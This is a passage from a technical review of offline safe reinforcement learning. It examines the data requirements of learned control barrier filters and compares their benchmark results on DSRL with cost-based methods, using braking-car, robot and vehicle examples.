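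*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) also avoids a model. It estimates the certificate's expected next value directly, using a weighted average of outcomes recorded after similar states and actions. The certificate is a risk score that is at most a at the start, is at least b in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average. A theorem from the 1960s bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps by (a + cT)/b. With a = 0.01, b = 1, c = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 11%.

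The guarantee now depends on the estimate of c, as it depended on f and g before. If the true c is 0.001 larger than the estimate, the bound rises above 100% and guarantees nothing. Majumdar and colleagues prove that the learned certificate converges to the true one as data accumulate, assuming the system's transition probabilities belong to a particular family of functions. Their method collects data online.

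With only a log, an engineer can measure the errors of a dynamics model or a one-step score on held-out transitions, because both have recorded targets, and can set a margin from those errors, with the weaknesses described above. A recursive value has no recorded target, because the log does not contain the best future from each state. A small Bellman error on held-out transitions shows only that the network's values are consistent with one another under the recursion, and even a constant function can have zero Bellman error when the recursion is undiscounted.

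## What the dataset must contain for a barrier to be learned

States and actions alone do not show which states are unsafe, even with a perfect dynamics model, so someone has to specify them. The dataset must also contain enough examples near unsafe states for the learner to find the edge of the viable set.

### Labels, margins and one-bit costs

Safety information comes in three forms. The table shows each one for the braking car from earlier, which is moving at 3 m/s toward a wall 2 m away and can no longer stop in time.

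| Form | What someone must supply | Entry for this car | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| State label | "Safe" or "unsafe" for at least some states | Safe, if labels mark present violation | Fixes the sign of B |
| Safety margin function l | A formula for the distance to a violation | 2 | Caps B from above |
| One-bit cost | 0 or 1 for each transition | 0 | Removes states with a cost of 1 |

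The three entries constrain B differently, though none of them shows that the crash is certain. A margin of 2 requires only that B be at most 2, which allows the correct value of −2.5 (full braking would take the car 2.5 m past the wall). A cost of 0 leaves the state in the candidate set, but later steps of a recursion can still remove it. A "safe" label wrongly requires B to be positive.

An engineer can also evaluate a margin formula anywhere, including inside an obstacle where nobody drove, while a one-bit cost is known only at logged transitions. But some constraints are hard to turn into a formula. In the benchmark tasks that Wang and Zhang call Run, a cost of 1 can mean that the robot left its corridor or moved too fast. A single margin would be the smaller of a distance and a speed difference, so someone has to decide how many metres should count the same as one metre per second. This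 was easier in Tayal and colleagues' boat task, where both constraints were distances to obstacles.

A real car cannot drive past a solid wall, so its recorded distance never drops below zero and the margin never becomes negative. The engineer has to subtract a clearance from the distance or give contact a negative value. The size of that value matters because discounting hides a shallow violation sooner than a deep one.

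If costs are one-bit, the dataset must also record whether each episode ended because the robot fell or because time ran out. Without this record, the learner will either treat falls as safe or treat long, safe episodes as failures. Wang and Zhang count a fall as a violation even if its cost is zero, and do not count a time limit as one.

### When labels mark doomed states as safe

In their simulated locomotion tasks, Tabbara and Sibai labelled a state unsafe if the robot was over the speed limit and safe otherwise. Labelling the braking car's states in the same way would mark every state before contact as safe.

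If the car brakes fully from 3 m/s, starting 2 m from the wall, it hits the wall after 0.76 s, still moving at 2.2 m/s. With time steps of 0.1 s, the log contains eight states before the crash and a ninth in contact with the wall. The labels require B to be positive at the first eight states and negative at the ninth. The barrier condition requires that some action keep B from crossing zero, but here B crosses zero even under full braking, the car's safest action. So no function can fit these labels and satisfy the barrier condition at all eight states.

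The training loss may not reveal this contradiction. In the first version of Tabbara and Sibai's method, the ascent term imposes the barrier condition only on transitions that end in a safe state, so it skips the transition that crosses zero, which ends in an unsafe one. A function that stays positive almost to the wall and then drops sharply therefore fits every logged transition. A filter built on it would first intervene about 15 cm from the wall.

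Tabbara and Sibai's 2D navigation task avoids the problem because the agent can stop at once, so every state outside the obstacle is viable. In the image-based task, they also labelled the 3-unit band around the obstacle unsafe instead of leaving it out. For the braking car, a 3 m band would cover speeds up to about 2.4 m/s, but at higher speeds some states from which the car cannot avoid a collision would still be labelled safe. Their revised definition of a safe state removes the contradiction, but it requires the user to know part of the viable set in advance.

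### Spreading a few labels

Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, label only the states whose status is clear. States on trajectories without a collision are safe, and the collision state is unsafe. The nine states before a collision get no label, since the robot could still have escaped from some of them. Training then assigns labels to those states in three steps:

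1. A network called the actor learns which action leads to the highest B at the next state.
2. The program computes the next state under that action.
3. If B is positive there and the next state passes a rejection test, the original state counts as safe. Otherwise it counts as unsafe.

This resembles the recursion in V-OCBF but uses a sign instead of a value. In the braking example, the last state before the wall becomes unsafe because even full braking leads to contact. The state before it then becomes unsafe for the same reason, and this repeats backwards. The program starts this step only after the first tenth of training, so that B can learn from the clear labels first.

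If earlier states on a crash trajectory are labeled safe, the unlabeled window before the crash must cover every state from which the crash is unavoidable. A car that starts braking at 3 m/s just under 4.5 m from the wall can no longer avoid it, and hits it almost 3 seconds later. The simulations use a window of nine 0.2 s steps, or 1.8 seconds, so the first states after the car starts braking would be wrongly labeled safe.

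The rejection test is meant to filter out unfamiliar next states, where the value of B is a guess. It uses two classifiers that share all but their last layer and are trained on the labelled states. One classifies a state as safe if its score is above 0.1, the other only if its score is above 0.9. A next state passes if both classify it as safe. Where the labels are mixed, the two tend to disagree, and the program rejects the state. But the training loss includes no states far from the data, so training doesn't make the classifiers disagree on them. The test is therefore better at finding ambiguous states than unfamiliar ones.

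Yu and colleagues also want to learn from logs that mix good and bad drivers. Castañeda and colleagues impose the barrier condition on every logged action, which can be wrong for such logs. Suppose the braking car is 2 m from the wall at 1 m/s, so that B = d − v²/2 is 1.5. The driver speeds up at 1 m/s² for a moment, then brakes in time. While the car speeds up, B falls by 2 per second, but with κ(B) = 0.1B, which Yu and colleagues use, the condition allows a fall of only 0.15 per second. Imposing the condition on that action would push B away from a valid barrier function, although the driver was safe. Yu and colleagues impose the condition only on the actor's action, which here would be full braking.

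Their loss has no positive margins ε, so a function B that is zero everywhere would have zero loss. In simulation, B shrank towards zero on two of the three vehicle models. Dividing B by its average over a sample of safe states prevented this.

### What the method assumes about the dynamics

The method is offline but not model-free, because Yu and colleagues assume access to the function f, which gives the next state for any state and action. They use f to assign labels and to train both the actor and B. At deployment, the program samples candidate actions, uses f to compute the next state for each, discards the actions that fail either test, and picks the one that makes the most progress towards the goal. The dynamics need not be control-affine, because the method does not use a quadratic program.

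This is a mild assumption for a wheeled robot, whose equations of motion are simple. Pedestrians have no such equations, so training takes their next positions from the log. Those positions are not available at deployment, and Yu and colleagues do not explain how the program then predicts where people will walk.

### Results on a real robot

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s that had to avoid moving pedestrians. The data came from 40 minutes of manual driving, or only about 16,000 time steps at 0.15 s each, with about 15 minutes of successful driving and 25 minutes ending in deliberate failures. Each controller made 30 runs. The closest approach is an average over successful runs only.

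| Controller | Successful runs | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 93.3% | 0.58 m |
| Standard neural barrier | 46.7% | 0.61 m |
| Potential field, a hand-made rule that steers away from obstacles | 80.0% | 0.67 m |
| ROS 1 navigation software | 80.0% | 0.70 m |
| ROS 2 navigation software | 86.7% | 0.68 m |

The gap between the learned barrier and the standard neural barrier is large, at 14 runs out of 30. The gap to the ROS 2 software is two runs, too small to show that the learned barrier is safer. The learned barrier also let the robot pass closer to people.

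The robot test does not isolate the effect of spreading labels, because the standard barrier also lacked the actor and the rescaling of B. In simulation, learning slowed noticeably without the rejection test. Yu and colleagues attribute all the robot's failures to pedestrians who moved in ways absent from the log.

Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023) also try to reduce labelling in *ConBaT*. They train a transformer to predict safe robot actions from demonstrations, with a critic that needs very few safety labels. At deployment, the method uses a small optimisation to search for actions that keep future states inside the learned safe set.

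### What the behaviour policy leaves out

Even with correct labels and a perfect fit, the learned set can be too small, because the dataset doesn't record what untried actions would have done. Suppose the braking car's driver never brakes harder than 0.5 m/s², half of what the car can do. Stopping from speed v then takes v² metres instead of v²/2. At 2 m from the wall, the log contains evidence of stopping in time only for speeds up to 1.4 m/s, although the car could stop from 2 m/s. Within any given distance of the wall, the log contains such evidence for about 71% of the viable combinations of distance and speed.

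Wang and Zhang's recovery theorem has the same limit, since it covers only states where the behaviour policy was likely enough to stay safe.

A log can lack states as well as actions. If the gentle driver sometimes reaches 1.8 m/s at 2 m and hits the wall, the log contains those states, and B learns a score that is too low for them. If the driver never goes that fast, B has no target for those states and could take any value there. Logs from a careful expert usually lack such states, and this is more dangerous than lacking actions because B may be too high.

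Tayal and colleagues' car dataset is at the other extreme. They started 1,500 trajectories at positions and headings drawn uniformly from the whole state space and drew the steering at random from its full range. Each trajectory lasted 500 steps of 0.01 s, giving 750,000 transitions in total, though their list of training settings gives the dataset size as 75,000.

If the program redrew the steering at every step, the turns would mostly cancel, and the heading would typically change by only about 0.13 rad (7°) over 500 steps, compared with 5 rad under constant full steering. Hardly any trajectory would then contain a sustained swerve, so a method that classified states by how their own trajectory ended would classify many viable states as doomed. A recursion can combine single steps from different trajectories into a swerve, because the log contains examples of hard steering close to almost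 every state.

Tayal and colleagues ran more than 100,000 simulations from uniformly sampled starting states to estimate the share from which each controller stayed safe. The share was 92.6% for V-OCBF, 90.9% for Tabbara and Sibai's conservative barrier and 81.9% for a plain neural barrier. The maximum possible was about 95%, because the car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.6 and the obstacle has a radius of 0.2, which leaves about 5% of starting states inside the obstacle or too close to it to turn away. V-OCBF came within about two percentage points of that maximum, but the dataset had nearly ideal coverage. Tayal and colleagues did not repeat the test with a narrower dataset.

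Public benchmark logs have gaps, and a method has to decide how much evidence to require before it accepts a state. In Monotone Viability Learning, the support threshold sets this requirement. Wang and Zhang varied it on three tasks:

- With a simulated drone that flies in circles, raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.2 cut cost substantially and also lowered reward. At 0.3, cost rose again and reward fell further.
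- With a car that drives in circles, reward was stable up to 0.1 and then declined, with little reduction in cost.
- On a driving task in dense traffic, the threshold made little difference.

A stricter threshold can therefore remove useful states without making the controller safer. It also cannot make up for a missing action, because an action with no records fails at any threshold.

### Whether the log needs violations

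If every trajectory in a log stays safe and runs long enough to establish that its states are viable, the log contains no examples of nonviable states. An engineer with a margin formula can add states inside an obstacle, such as a wall, as negative examples. The data will still lack states in which a car has not yet hit the wall but is moving too fast to stop, because the log contains no failed stops.

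Methods that use only safe data, such as those of Robey and colleagues and Castañeda and colleagues, fill this gap by treating unfamiliar states as unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai tested an extreme version of this idea. From each safe state in the log, they sampled random actions, predicted one step ahead, and labelled every predicted state unsafe, however likely the action was. They used the resulting barrier to filter five controllers on two simulated robots. The table gives the average normalized cost.

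| Robot | No filter | Filter, medium network | Filter, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1.49 | 6.92 | 6.63 |
| Hopper | 0.74 | 1.02 | 1.90 |

On average, the filtered robots violated the speed limit more than the unfiltered ones. Tabbara and Sibai point out that neighbouring states receive conflicting labels, as in the 2D task. They also cite earlier work which found that giving high costs to both unsafe and unfamiliar actions can make a learned function generalise poorly. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the labelling, so it shows a risk with dense logs but does not settle how well methods that use only safe data work in general.

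Yu and colleagues could collect 25 minutes of real failures because their robot moves at 0.22 m/s and can bump into things with little harm. Unsafe data can also be collected without a collision. In Tabbara and Sibai's navigation data, the obstacle grows, so early trajectories can pass through space that it later occupies. Those trajectories count as unsafe although the agent hit nothing. Similarly, an engineer could drive a car in an empty yard and afterwards add a wall to the map across the car's path.

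This works when the constraint does not change the motion, as with a speed limit or a no-go zone. It fails when the violation is physical, such as a walking robot falling over, because the dataset must then include falls, either real or from a simulator that reproduces them.

### Tests of dataset size

Yu and colleagues varied the amount of data for one simulated vehicle, typically using 5,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled states. Even a small number of unlabelled states sped up learning. With plenty of unlabelled data, adding more labelled states beyond a certain number made no difference. They explain that the labelled safe states may come from cautious driving, far from the true boundary, while the unlabelled ones often come from aggressive driving close to it.

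Wang and Zhang trained their safety networks on 25% to 100% of the available data for three benchmark tasks, and reward and cost stayed about the same. This is limited evidence that the safety networks need little data, because they kept the policy that proposes actions and the cost critic that chooses the fallback action fixed. In a separate test, the policy kept its average cost within the limit without any safety networks, so poorer networks could worsen the results only to a limited extent.

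Both experiments changed the amount of data more than its composition. A random quarter of a log has roughly the same mix of behaviours as the whole, including emergency manoeuvres. Removing every hard swerve would be a more informative test. Wang and Zhang's Dubins car would suit this test well because they already have a numerical solution for its viable set, but they used only one dataset for that system. That dataset covered the boundary well because it combined uniformly sampled starting states with extra ones near the obstacle.

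### Observations that do not determine the state

So far we have assumed that each record contains the full state, but many robots log only sensor readings. A lidar scanner measures distance but not speed. When the braking car is 2 m from the wall, the scanner gives the same reading whether the car is moving at 1 m/s and can stop or at 3 m/s and cannot. Any function of that single reading has the same value at both speeds, so it cannot separate the safe state from the unsafe one.

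Which of these happens depends on the training method. The correct scores are 1.5 for the slow car and −2.5 for the fast one. If the log contains both equally often, training on the mean gives −0.5, and the filter rejects both. Training on the 0.9 expectile gives 1.1, and the filter accepts both. The expectile was meant to favour the better action, but here it favours the safer hidden state, just as it favoured the lucky outcomes described earlier.

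The usual remedy is to include past readings. Speed can be estimated from two readings 0.1 s apart, but 1 cm of noise in each gives an error of about 0.14 m/s. At 2 m/s, this error changes the calculated stopping distance by nearly 0.3 m. A longer history reduces the noise but makes the estimate slower to respond when the speed changes. Yu and colleagues include three past steps for each pedestrian in an 11-number state, and leave lidar and camera input to future work.

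Tabbara and Sibai's image-based filter encodes one image at a time, which is enough for their task because the agent's position is its whole state. They write that more complex, partially observed environments would need a world model, a learned simulator that can carry information from one step to the next. Castañeda and colleagues' encoder already takes the previous latent state and action as inputs, so it can in principle infer speed.

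If a pedestrian has been behind a parked van the whole time, even the robot's full history of sensor readings won't show it, so the same readings can be followed by either a clear road or a collision. A safety filter has to allow for the worst case consistent with those readings, but the dataset contains that case only if someone stepped out while the robot was recording.

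## How barrier methods and cost critics compare on offline safe RL benchmarks

Most papers on offline safe reinforcement learning test their methods on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a public set of logs from Liu and colleagues. Barrier papers also use parts of it, so DSRL is the closest thing to a shared benchmark for barrier methods and cost critics.

### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL contains about 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks:

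- 16 navigation tasks in the Safety Gymnasium simulator, where a small robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles under safety constraints such as avoiding obstacles.
- 5 velocity tasks in the same simulator, where the robots Ant, Half Cheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker move forward as fast as they can under a speed limit.
- 8 tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, where a ball, a car, a drone or an ant-like robot runs or circles. Episodes are shorter than in Safety Gymnasium.
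- 9 driving tasks in MetaDrive, which combine three levels of difficulty with three densities of traffic.

Liu and colleagues produced the logs by training many controllers in the simulators, using several safe reinforcement learning algorithms and different cost limits. They pooled the trajectories, plotted each one by its total reward and total cost, and deleted trajectories where the plot was crowded. The remaining trajectories range widely from cautious to reckless.

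These logs are favourable for learning a barrier because they contain both violations and safe runs and come from controllers that could do the task. The deletions also change how often each action appears, which affects anything that depends on those frequencies, such as expectile regression and the 10% support threshold in Monotone Viability Learning.

A policy's score has two parts. If R is its total reward per episode, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest total rewards known for the task, then

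normalized reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

A policy that does worse than the worst known trajectory gets a negative score. Normalized cost is the policy's total cost divided by the cost limit. On the velocity tasks, each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the total cost, so with a cost limit of 20, a normalized cost of 0.5 means ten speeding steps per episode.

Liu and colleagues train every method at three cost limits with three random seeds, run each resulting policy for 20 episodes, and average the normalized costs over the 180 episodes for each task. This average can hide a failure at the strictest limit. For example, if the limits were 10, 20 and 40, a policy that always had a cost of 15 would have normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and their average of 0.875 would count as safe.

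They also tuned each method's settings by running trained policies in the simulator, to measure the best each method can achieve. They acknowledge that tuning without such runs is an open problem, so an engineer who has only logged data should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

### Scores of the cost-based methods

The DSRL results cover seven methods, none of them a barrier method. BC-All applies behavior cloning to the whole dataset, and BC-Safe applies it only to the trajectories that meet the cost limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that generates actions to match a target reward and cost. The other four are CPQ, COptiDICE, and the Lagrangian versions of BCQ and BEAR.

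Each cell in the next table gives average normalized reward, then average normalized cost, except in the last column, which counts the tasks on which a method's average cost was below the limit. The velocity and navigation columns split the published Safety Gymnasium average in two.

| Method | Velocity (5) | Navigation (16) | Bullet (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
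| BC-All | 0.78 / 6.36 | 0.36 / 1.98 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.70 / 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.81 / 0.41 | 0.45 / 1.26 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.82 / 6.83 | 0.41 / 2.19 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.29 / 3.57 | 0.42 / 2.42 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | −0.08 / 1.14 | 0.38 / 3.31 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
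| COptiDICE | 0.51 / 2.62 | 0.33 / 2.66 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

BC-Safe, the simplest safe method, met the cost limit most often but gave up a lot of reward outside the velocity tasks. CDT usually earned more reward but exceeded the limit on 17 tasks. CPQ met the limit on 20 tasks, but that count overstates how well it did. It includes all nine driving tasks, where CPQ's reward was below zero, so it was safe there without doing anything useful. On the two tasks in which a car presses buttons, CPQ's cost was about 10 and 13 times the limit.

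The velocity tasks, which are the part of DSRL that the barrier filters use, are the easiest for the better cost-based methods. CDT met the cost limit on all five, with a normalized reward of 0.81, but on only four of the 16 navigation tasks. This is probably because a speed limit is the same everywhere, so a policy can stay safe by copying the slower trajectories, whereas a navigating robot has to react to where the hazards are.

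Liu and colleagues also altered the logs to see which methods would suffer:

- With fewer trajectories, most methods had higher costs. CDT was robust to this change, while BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ were sensitive to it.
- They removed the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the log, so that the most rewarding behaviour left was unsafe. On the Bullet tasks this usually raised both cost and reward.
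- They relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the trajectories, changing high-cost ones to look cheap and rewarding. CPQ lost much of its reward on the Safety Gymnasium tasks and its cost rose.

The relabelling test would affect barrier methods differently depending on the safety information they use. V-OCBF computes its margin from the recorded state, so a false cost entry would not affect its barrier. The test could badly affect Monotone Viability Learning, which permanently treats a state as safe if a run of zero-cost transitions follows it. If the relabelling set the cost of a real violation to zero, the method would treat the states before that violation as safe.

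### Barrier filters on Swimmer and Hopper

Tabbara and Sibai tested barrier filters on two of the velocity tasks. They trained five controllers on the DSRL logs, two by behavior cloning and one each with COptiDICE, BEAR-Lagrangian and BCQ-Lagrangian. They ran each controller alone and with each filter, always with a cost limit of 20. Each filtered result is an average over three trained barriers, with 20 runs per barrier. FISOR is a complete controller, so they ran it without a filter.

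The table gives the average over the five controllers, again as reward and then cost.

| Filter | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 / 1.49 | 0.29 / 0.74 |
| Plain barrier | 0.26 / 2.34 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| Conservative barrier | 0.30 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.31 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.39 / 5.10 | 0.35 / 2.23 |
| FISOR | −0.08 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.03 |

The conservative barrier cut the average cost by about 60% on both robots and barely changed the reward. The filter was meant to prevent all speeding, but a normalized cost of 0.59 at a limit of 20 still means about 12 speeding steps per episode.

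Two of the filters made Swimmer less safe than no filter, though the evidence is weak for one of them, the plain barrier. Its higher average cost comes from two controllers, where its cost was 5.05 ± 2.84 and 4.69 ± 3.20. These wide spreads mean that the three trained barriers differed greatly from each other. With the other three controllers, the plain barrier's cost was about the same as with no filter or slightly lower.

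The harm from the in-distribution barrier is much clearer. With COptiDICE on Swimmer, cost rose from 1.65 to 11.75, or from 33 to 235 speeding steps per episode. Tabbara and Sibai also tried two network sizes with three density thresholds each, and average cost was higher with the filter than without it in all six combinations on both robots. Reward usually rose too, which suggests that the filtered robots were running faster. A filter that steers towards familiar states need not slow a robot down if fast running is familiar or close to it.

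Averages over controllers are a strange measure here, since nobody would deploy all five. The individual results look different.

| Controller | Swimmer, no filter | Swimmer, conservative | Hopper, no filter | Hopper, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from all data | 0.44 / 2.26 | 0.39 / 0.94 | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.09 |
| Cloned from safe data | 0.43 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.56 / 0.05 |
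| COptiDICE | 0.30 / 1.65 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.03 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.16 / 0.61 | 0.09 / 0.42 | 0.16 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.20 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.25 / 2.82 | 0.29 / 1.40 | 0.50 / 3.09 | 0.37 / 1.16 |

On Hopper, four of the five controllers were already within the limit without a filter, and about 90% of the improvement in the average came from BCQ-Lagrangian. Even with the conservative filter, BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on both robots. The controller cloned from safe data was the best choice on Hopper, and the filter made no real difference to it there. On Swimmer, the filter cut that controller's cost from 0.12 to 0.03, or from about two speeding steps per episode to fewer than one.

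The filter helped most with COptiDICE on Swimmer. The COptiDICE policy exceeded its cost limit, a common failing of cost critics, and the barrier cut its cost from 1.65 to 0.19 while lowering reward by 0.02. The two kinds of method can therefore work together, with a barrier correcting a policy trained under a cost limit.

FISOR had almost no violations, but its reward was close to that of the worst known trajectory. The flat margin that may have made it cautious on the Dubins car could also explain the low reward, because a policy that rejects many safe states moves very little. Tabbara and Sibai prefer the conservative filter around the safe-cloned controller, which had a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 0.03 on Swimmer. Their preference is reasonable, though most of this performance comes from the cloning.

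The barrier results use the best settings and training checkpoints for each robot, whereas Liu and colleagues used the final checkpoint. Choosing the best of several noisy measurements makes a method look better than it is. If a barrier's true normalized cost were 0.8 at every checkpoint and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest of five measurements would average about 0.57. The plain barrier had fewer candidate settings than the conservative one because it has no conservative penalty to tune.

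### V-OCBF on the ground vehicle

Tayal and colleagues ran the widest comparison of barrier filters against cost-based methods, using the simulated vehicle that must avoid a round obstacle. The training log contained random steering from random starting points. Each barrier filtered a controller cloned from that log, and all the barrier methods used the same network sizes and the same learned dynamics model. The table gives averages over 500 episodes with five random seeds.

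| Method | Safe episodes | Reward | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned controller alone | 48.9% | 20.5 | 42.5% |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 65.1% | 13.9 | 58.2% |
| COptiDICE | 68.9% | 15.3 | 62.3% |
| Plain barrier | 92.5% | 44.6 | 81.9% |
| In-distribution barrier | 92.9% | 48.2 | 83.3% |
| Conservative barrier | 93.6% | 49.7 | 90.9% |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 | 90.1% |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 | 92.6% |

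The safe set is the share of uniformly drawn starting states from which the vehicle stayed safe.

Under the cost-based methods COptiDICE and BEAR-Lagrangian, at least 31% of episodes ended in a collision, compared with 4.2% under FISOR and 1.7% under V-OCBF. V-OCBF's lead over FISOR is smaller, but it does not depend on careful tuning. V-OCBF stayed ahead at every network size tested, although its share of safe episodes fell to 96.5% with a small network. It also stayed ahead at every expectile level and with the least trained dynamics model.

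The reward column adds less information than it seems to. At each step until it collides, the vehicle earns 0.1 divided by its distance to the goal. The cloned controller imitates random steering, so it has no tendency to approach the goal, and the filter contains no information about the goal either. The filter still raised the reward from 20 to 55, so most of the gain must come from surviving longer. The five safest methods also rank in the same order in both columns.

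The safe-episode figures must come from easier starting states than the safe-set figures, because no controller could stay safe from more than about 95% of the uniformly drawn starting states.

This log of random steering is a poor fit for the plain and in-distribution barriers, which were designed for logs of safe demonstrations. It is an equally poor fit for COptiDICE and BEAR-Lagrangian, which stay close to the logged behaviour. It suits V-OCBF and FISOR, whose recursions can combine good steps from different trajectories.

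### The boat and the velocity tasks

For a boat that has to avoid two round obstacles in a strong current, Tayal and colleagues added four cost-based methods to the comparison: CPQ, CDT, WSAC (an actor-critic method with adversarial training) and C2IQL (a form of implicit Q-learning that takes the cost limit as an input).

| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| V-OCBF | 97.6% |
| Plain barrier | 88.4% |
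| COptiDICE | 87.9% |
| FISOR | 85.8% |
| WSAC | 79.3% |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 71.7% |
| C2IQL | 70.8% |
| CDT | 69.9% |
| CPQ | 54.1% |

V-OCBF ranked first again, but the order of the others changed. COptiDICE was 27 points behind FISOR on the vehicle but 2 points ahead of it on the boat, where FISOR also fell below the plain barrier. A method's rank among the baselines on one small task is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another. The boat results also omit reward, so a method could score well by avoiding the obstacles without attempting the task.

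The boat has only two state variables and the vehicle three, so Tayal and colleagues tested larger systems with the five velocity tasks in DSRL. They again used cloned controllers inside the filters, and started 500 episodes per task from random initial states. They published the comparison only as a plot of reward against violations. They report that V-OCBF had the fewest violations on all five tasks, close to zero, with satisfactory reward compared with the cloned controller. FISOR came close, and the other three barriers did much worse than they had on the vehicle.

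The V-OCBF paper gives figures for these tasks only in its test of expectile levels, where the method had no cost on three robots at the chosen level. The rewards there are raw totals. Without the lowest and highest known rewards for each task, readers cannot convert them to DSRL's scale or tell how much speed the robots gave up. A policy with zero cost can still be useless. In Liu and colleagues' results, BEAR-Lagrangian and CPQ both had zero cost on Ant, with a normalized reward of −1.01.

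The V-OCBF paper also uses weak baselines for these tasks. Its cost-based baselines are BEAR-Lagrangian and COptiDICE, which averaged 3.57 and 2.62 times the cost limit on the velocity tasks in DSRL. It leaves out BC-Safe and CDT, which averaged 0.52 and 0.41 times the limit and earned more reward. V-OCBF therefore beats cost-based methods that handle speed limits badly, but it has not been tested against the ones that handle them well.

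### Monotone Viability Learning and FOCAL

The barrier filters have not been tested on most of DSRL. Two methods from 2026 that score actions directly have been tested on more of it. Wang and Zhang evaluated one of them, Monotone Viability Learning, on 17 tasks, the eight in Bullet-Safety-Gym and the nine in MetaDrive. They report that it met the average cost limit on every task and had the lowest average cost of the methods they compared.

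Meeting the cost limit on all 17 tasks would be a strong result. Of the seven methods Liu and colleagues tested, BC-Safe did best, meeting the limit on 14 of these tasks, followed by CPQ with 13 and CDT with 12. This comparison is only rough because the cost limits may differ between the two papers.

It is harder to say how much of the result comes from the learned safe sets. The policy that proposes the actions is a more selective form of BC-Safe, and on the robot tasks it met the benchmark's average cost limit without the safe sets. Adding them lowered the cost further.

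Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL also met the cost limit on every DSRL task they tried, with rewards that matched or exceeded those of the baselines. FOCAL uses nearly the same safety scores as FISOR but changes how the policy learns from them, so a higher reward than FISOR's would suggest that the policy was the weak part of FISOR. They cite earlier work that found this step can affect performance as much as learning the scores does. FISOR's very low reward on Swimmer and Hopper could come from either the flat margin or the policy, and comparing FOCAL with FISOR on those robots would help show which.

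Both papers use a positive cost limit to judge safety, although their safety scores are designed for zero violations. Wang and Zhang state their objective as zero expected cost. Counting safe tasks doesn't distinguish between methods that keep every task within the limit.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

The same method can score very differently in two papers. On Hopper, a controller cloned from the whole log had a normalized reward of 0.65 and a cost of 6.39 in the results of Liu and colleagues, but 0.04 and 0.19 in those of Tabbara and Sibai, who used the DSRL data and its reference code. Cloning the whole log does not use a cost limit, so the limit cannot explain the difference in reward. The training or the evaluation must have differed in some other way, and the difference is larger than almost any effect of a filter on that robot.

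Reports also conflict on how the same filter fails. Tayal and colleagues write that the in-distribution barrier often set overly restrictive boundaries on the velocity tasks, which suppressed performance. Tabbara and Sibai found nearly the opposite on Swimmer and Hopper, where reward rose along with cost. Each group trained its own version, so each description may be accurate for the network tested.

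Methods also differ in what they know about safety:

| Method | Safety information in training | What the papers report |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods, CPQ, COptiDICE | Logged cost and a cost limit | Normalized cost over three limits |
| Conservative barrier | Safe and unsafe labels from the speed limit | Normalized cost at a limit of 20 |
| V-OCBF | Margin formula | Safe episodes, or violations per episode |
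| FOCAL | Logged cost, converted to 1 or −25 | Whether cost is within the limit |
| Monotone Viability Learning | Logged cost and physical failures | Whether cost is within the limit, and average cost |

V-OCBF's margin contains more information than a binary cost. Tayal and colleagues ran FISOR from its official code, which, according to Keswani and colleagues, builds a flat margin from the logged cost on DSRL. If Tayal and colleagues left that margin unchanged, some of V-OCBF's lead comes from its more informative margin. Training both methods with the same margin would settle whether this is the case, and would take little compute on the vehicle task.

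The choice of metric also favours one side. The share of episodes without a violation is the right measure for collisions, but a method trained to keep average cost below a positive limit can meet that objective and still score badly. DSRL's normalized cost has the reverse bias, because a policy gets no credit for eliminating violations once it is within the limit. On Swimmer, CDT used its allowance, with a cost of 0.96 and a reward of 0.66, while the conservative filter around the safe-cloned controller had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.45. Which result is better depends on whether a few seconds of speeding matter.

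A speed limit is also a mild test of a barrier. The margin is a simple formula, and a robot that breaks the limit can slow down again, so only the steps it spends above the limit count as unsafe. If it can slow down within a few steps, almost every state below the limit is viable, and a recursion has little long-range danger to detect, unlike in the braking-car example. Speed limits are still not trivial for a filter, as Kushwaha and Biron's results on Half Cheetah showed.

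The evidence that barrier filters prevent collisions comes from systems with two to four state variables, apart from the small wheeled robot of Yu and colleagues. The evidence on larger simulated robots comes from tasks with speed limits. The 16 navigation tasks in DSRL combine obstacles with more complicated observations, and CDT, the best cost-based method on the velocity tasks, failed on most of them. These navigation tasks would be a more informative test of barrier filters than any that Tabbara and Sibai or Tayal and colleagues used.

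V-OCBF and Monotone Viability Learning have no benchmark tasks in common either, although Wang and Zhang cite V-OCBF as related work. Both papers use a car that can only steer, but with different speeds, obstacle sizes and measures of the safe set.

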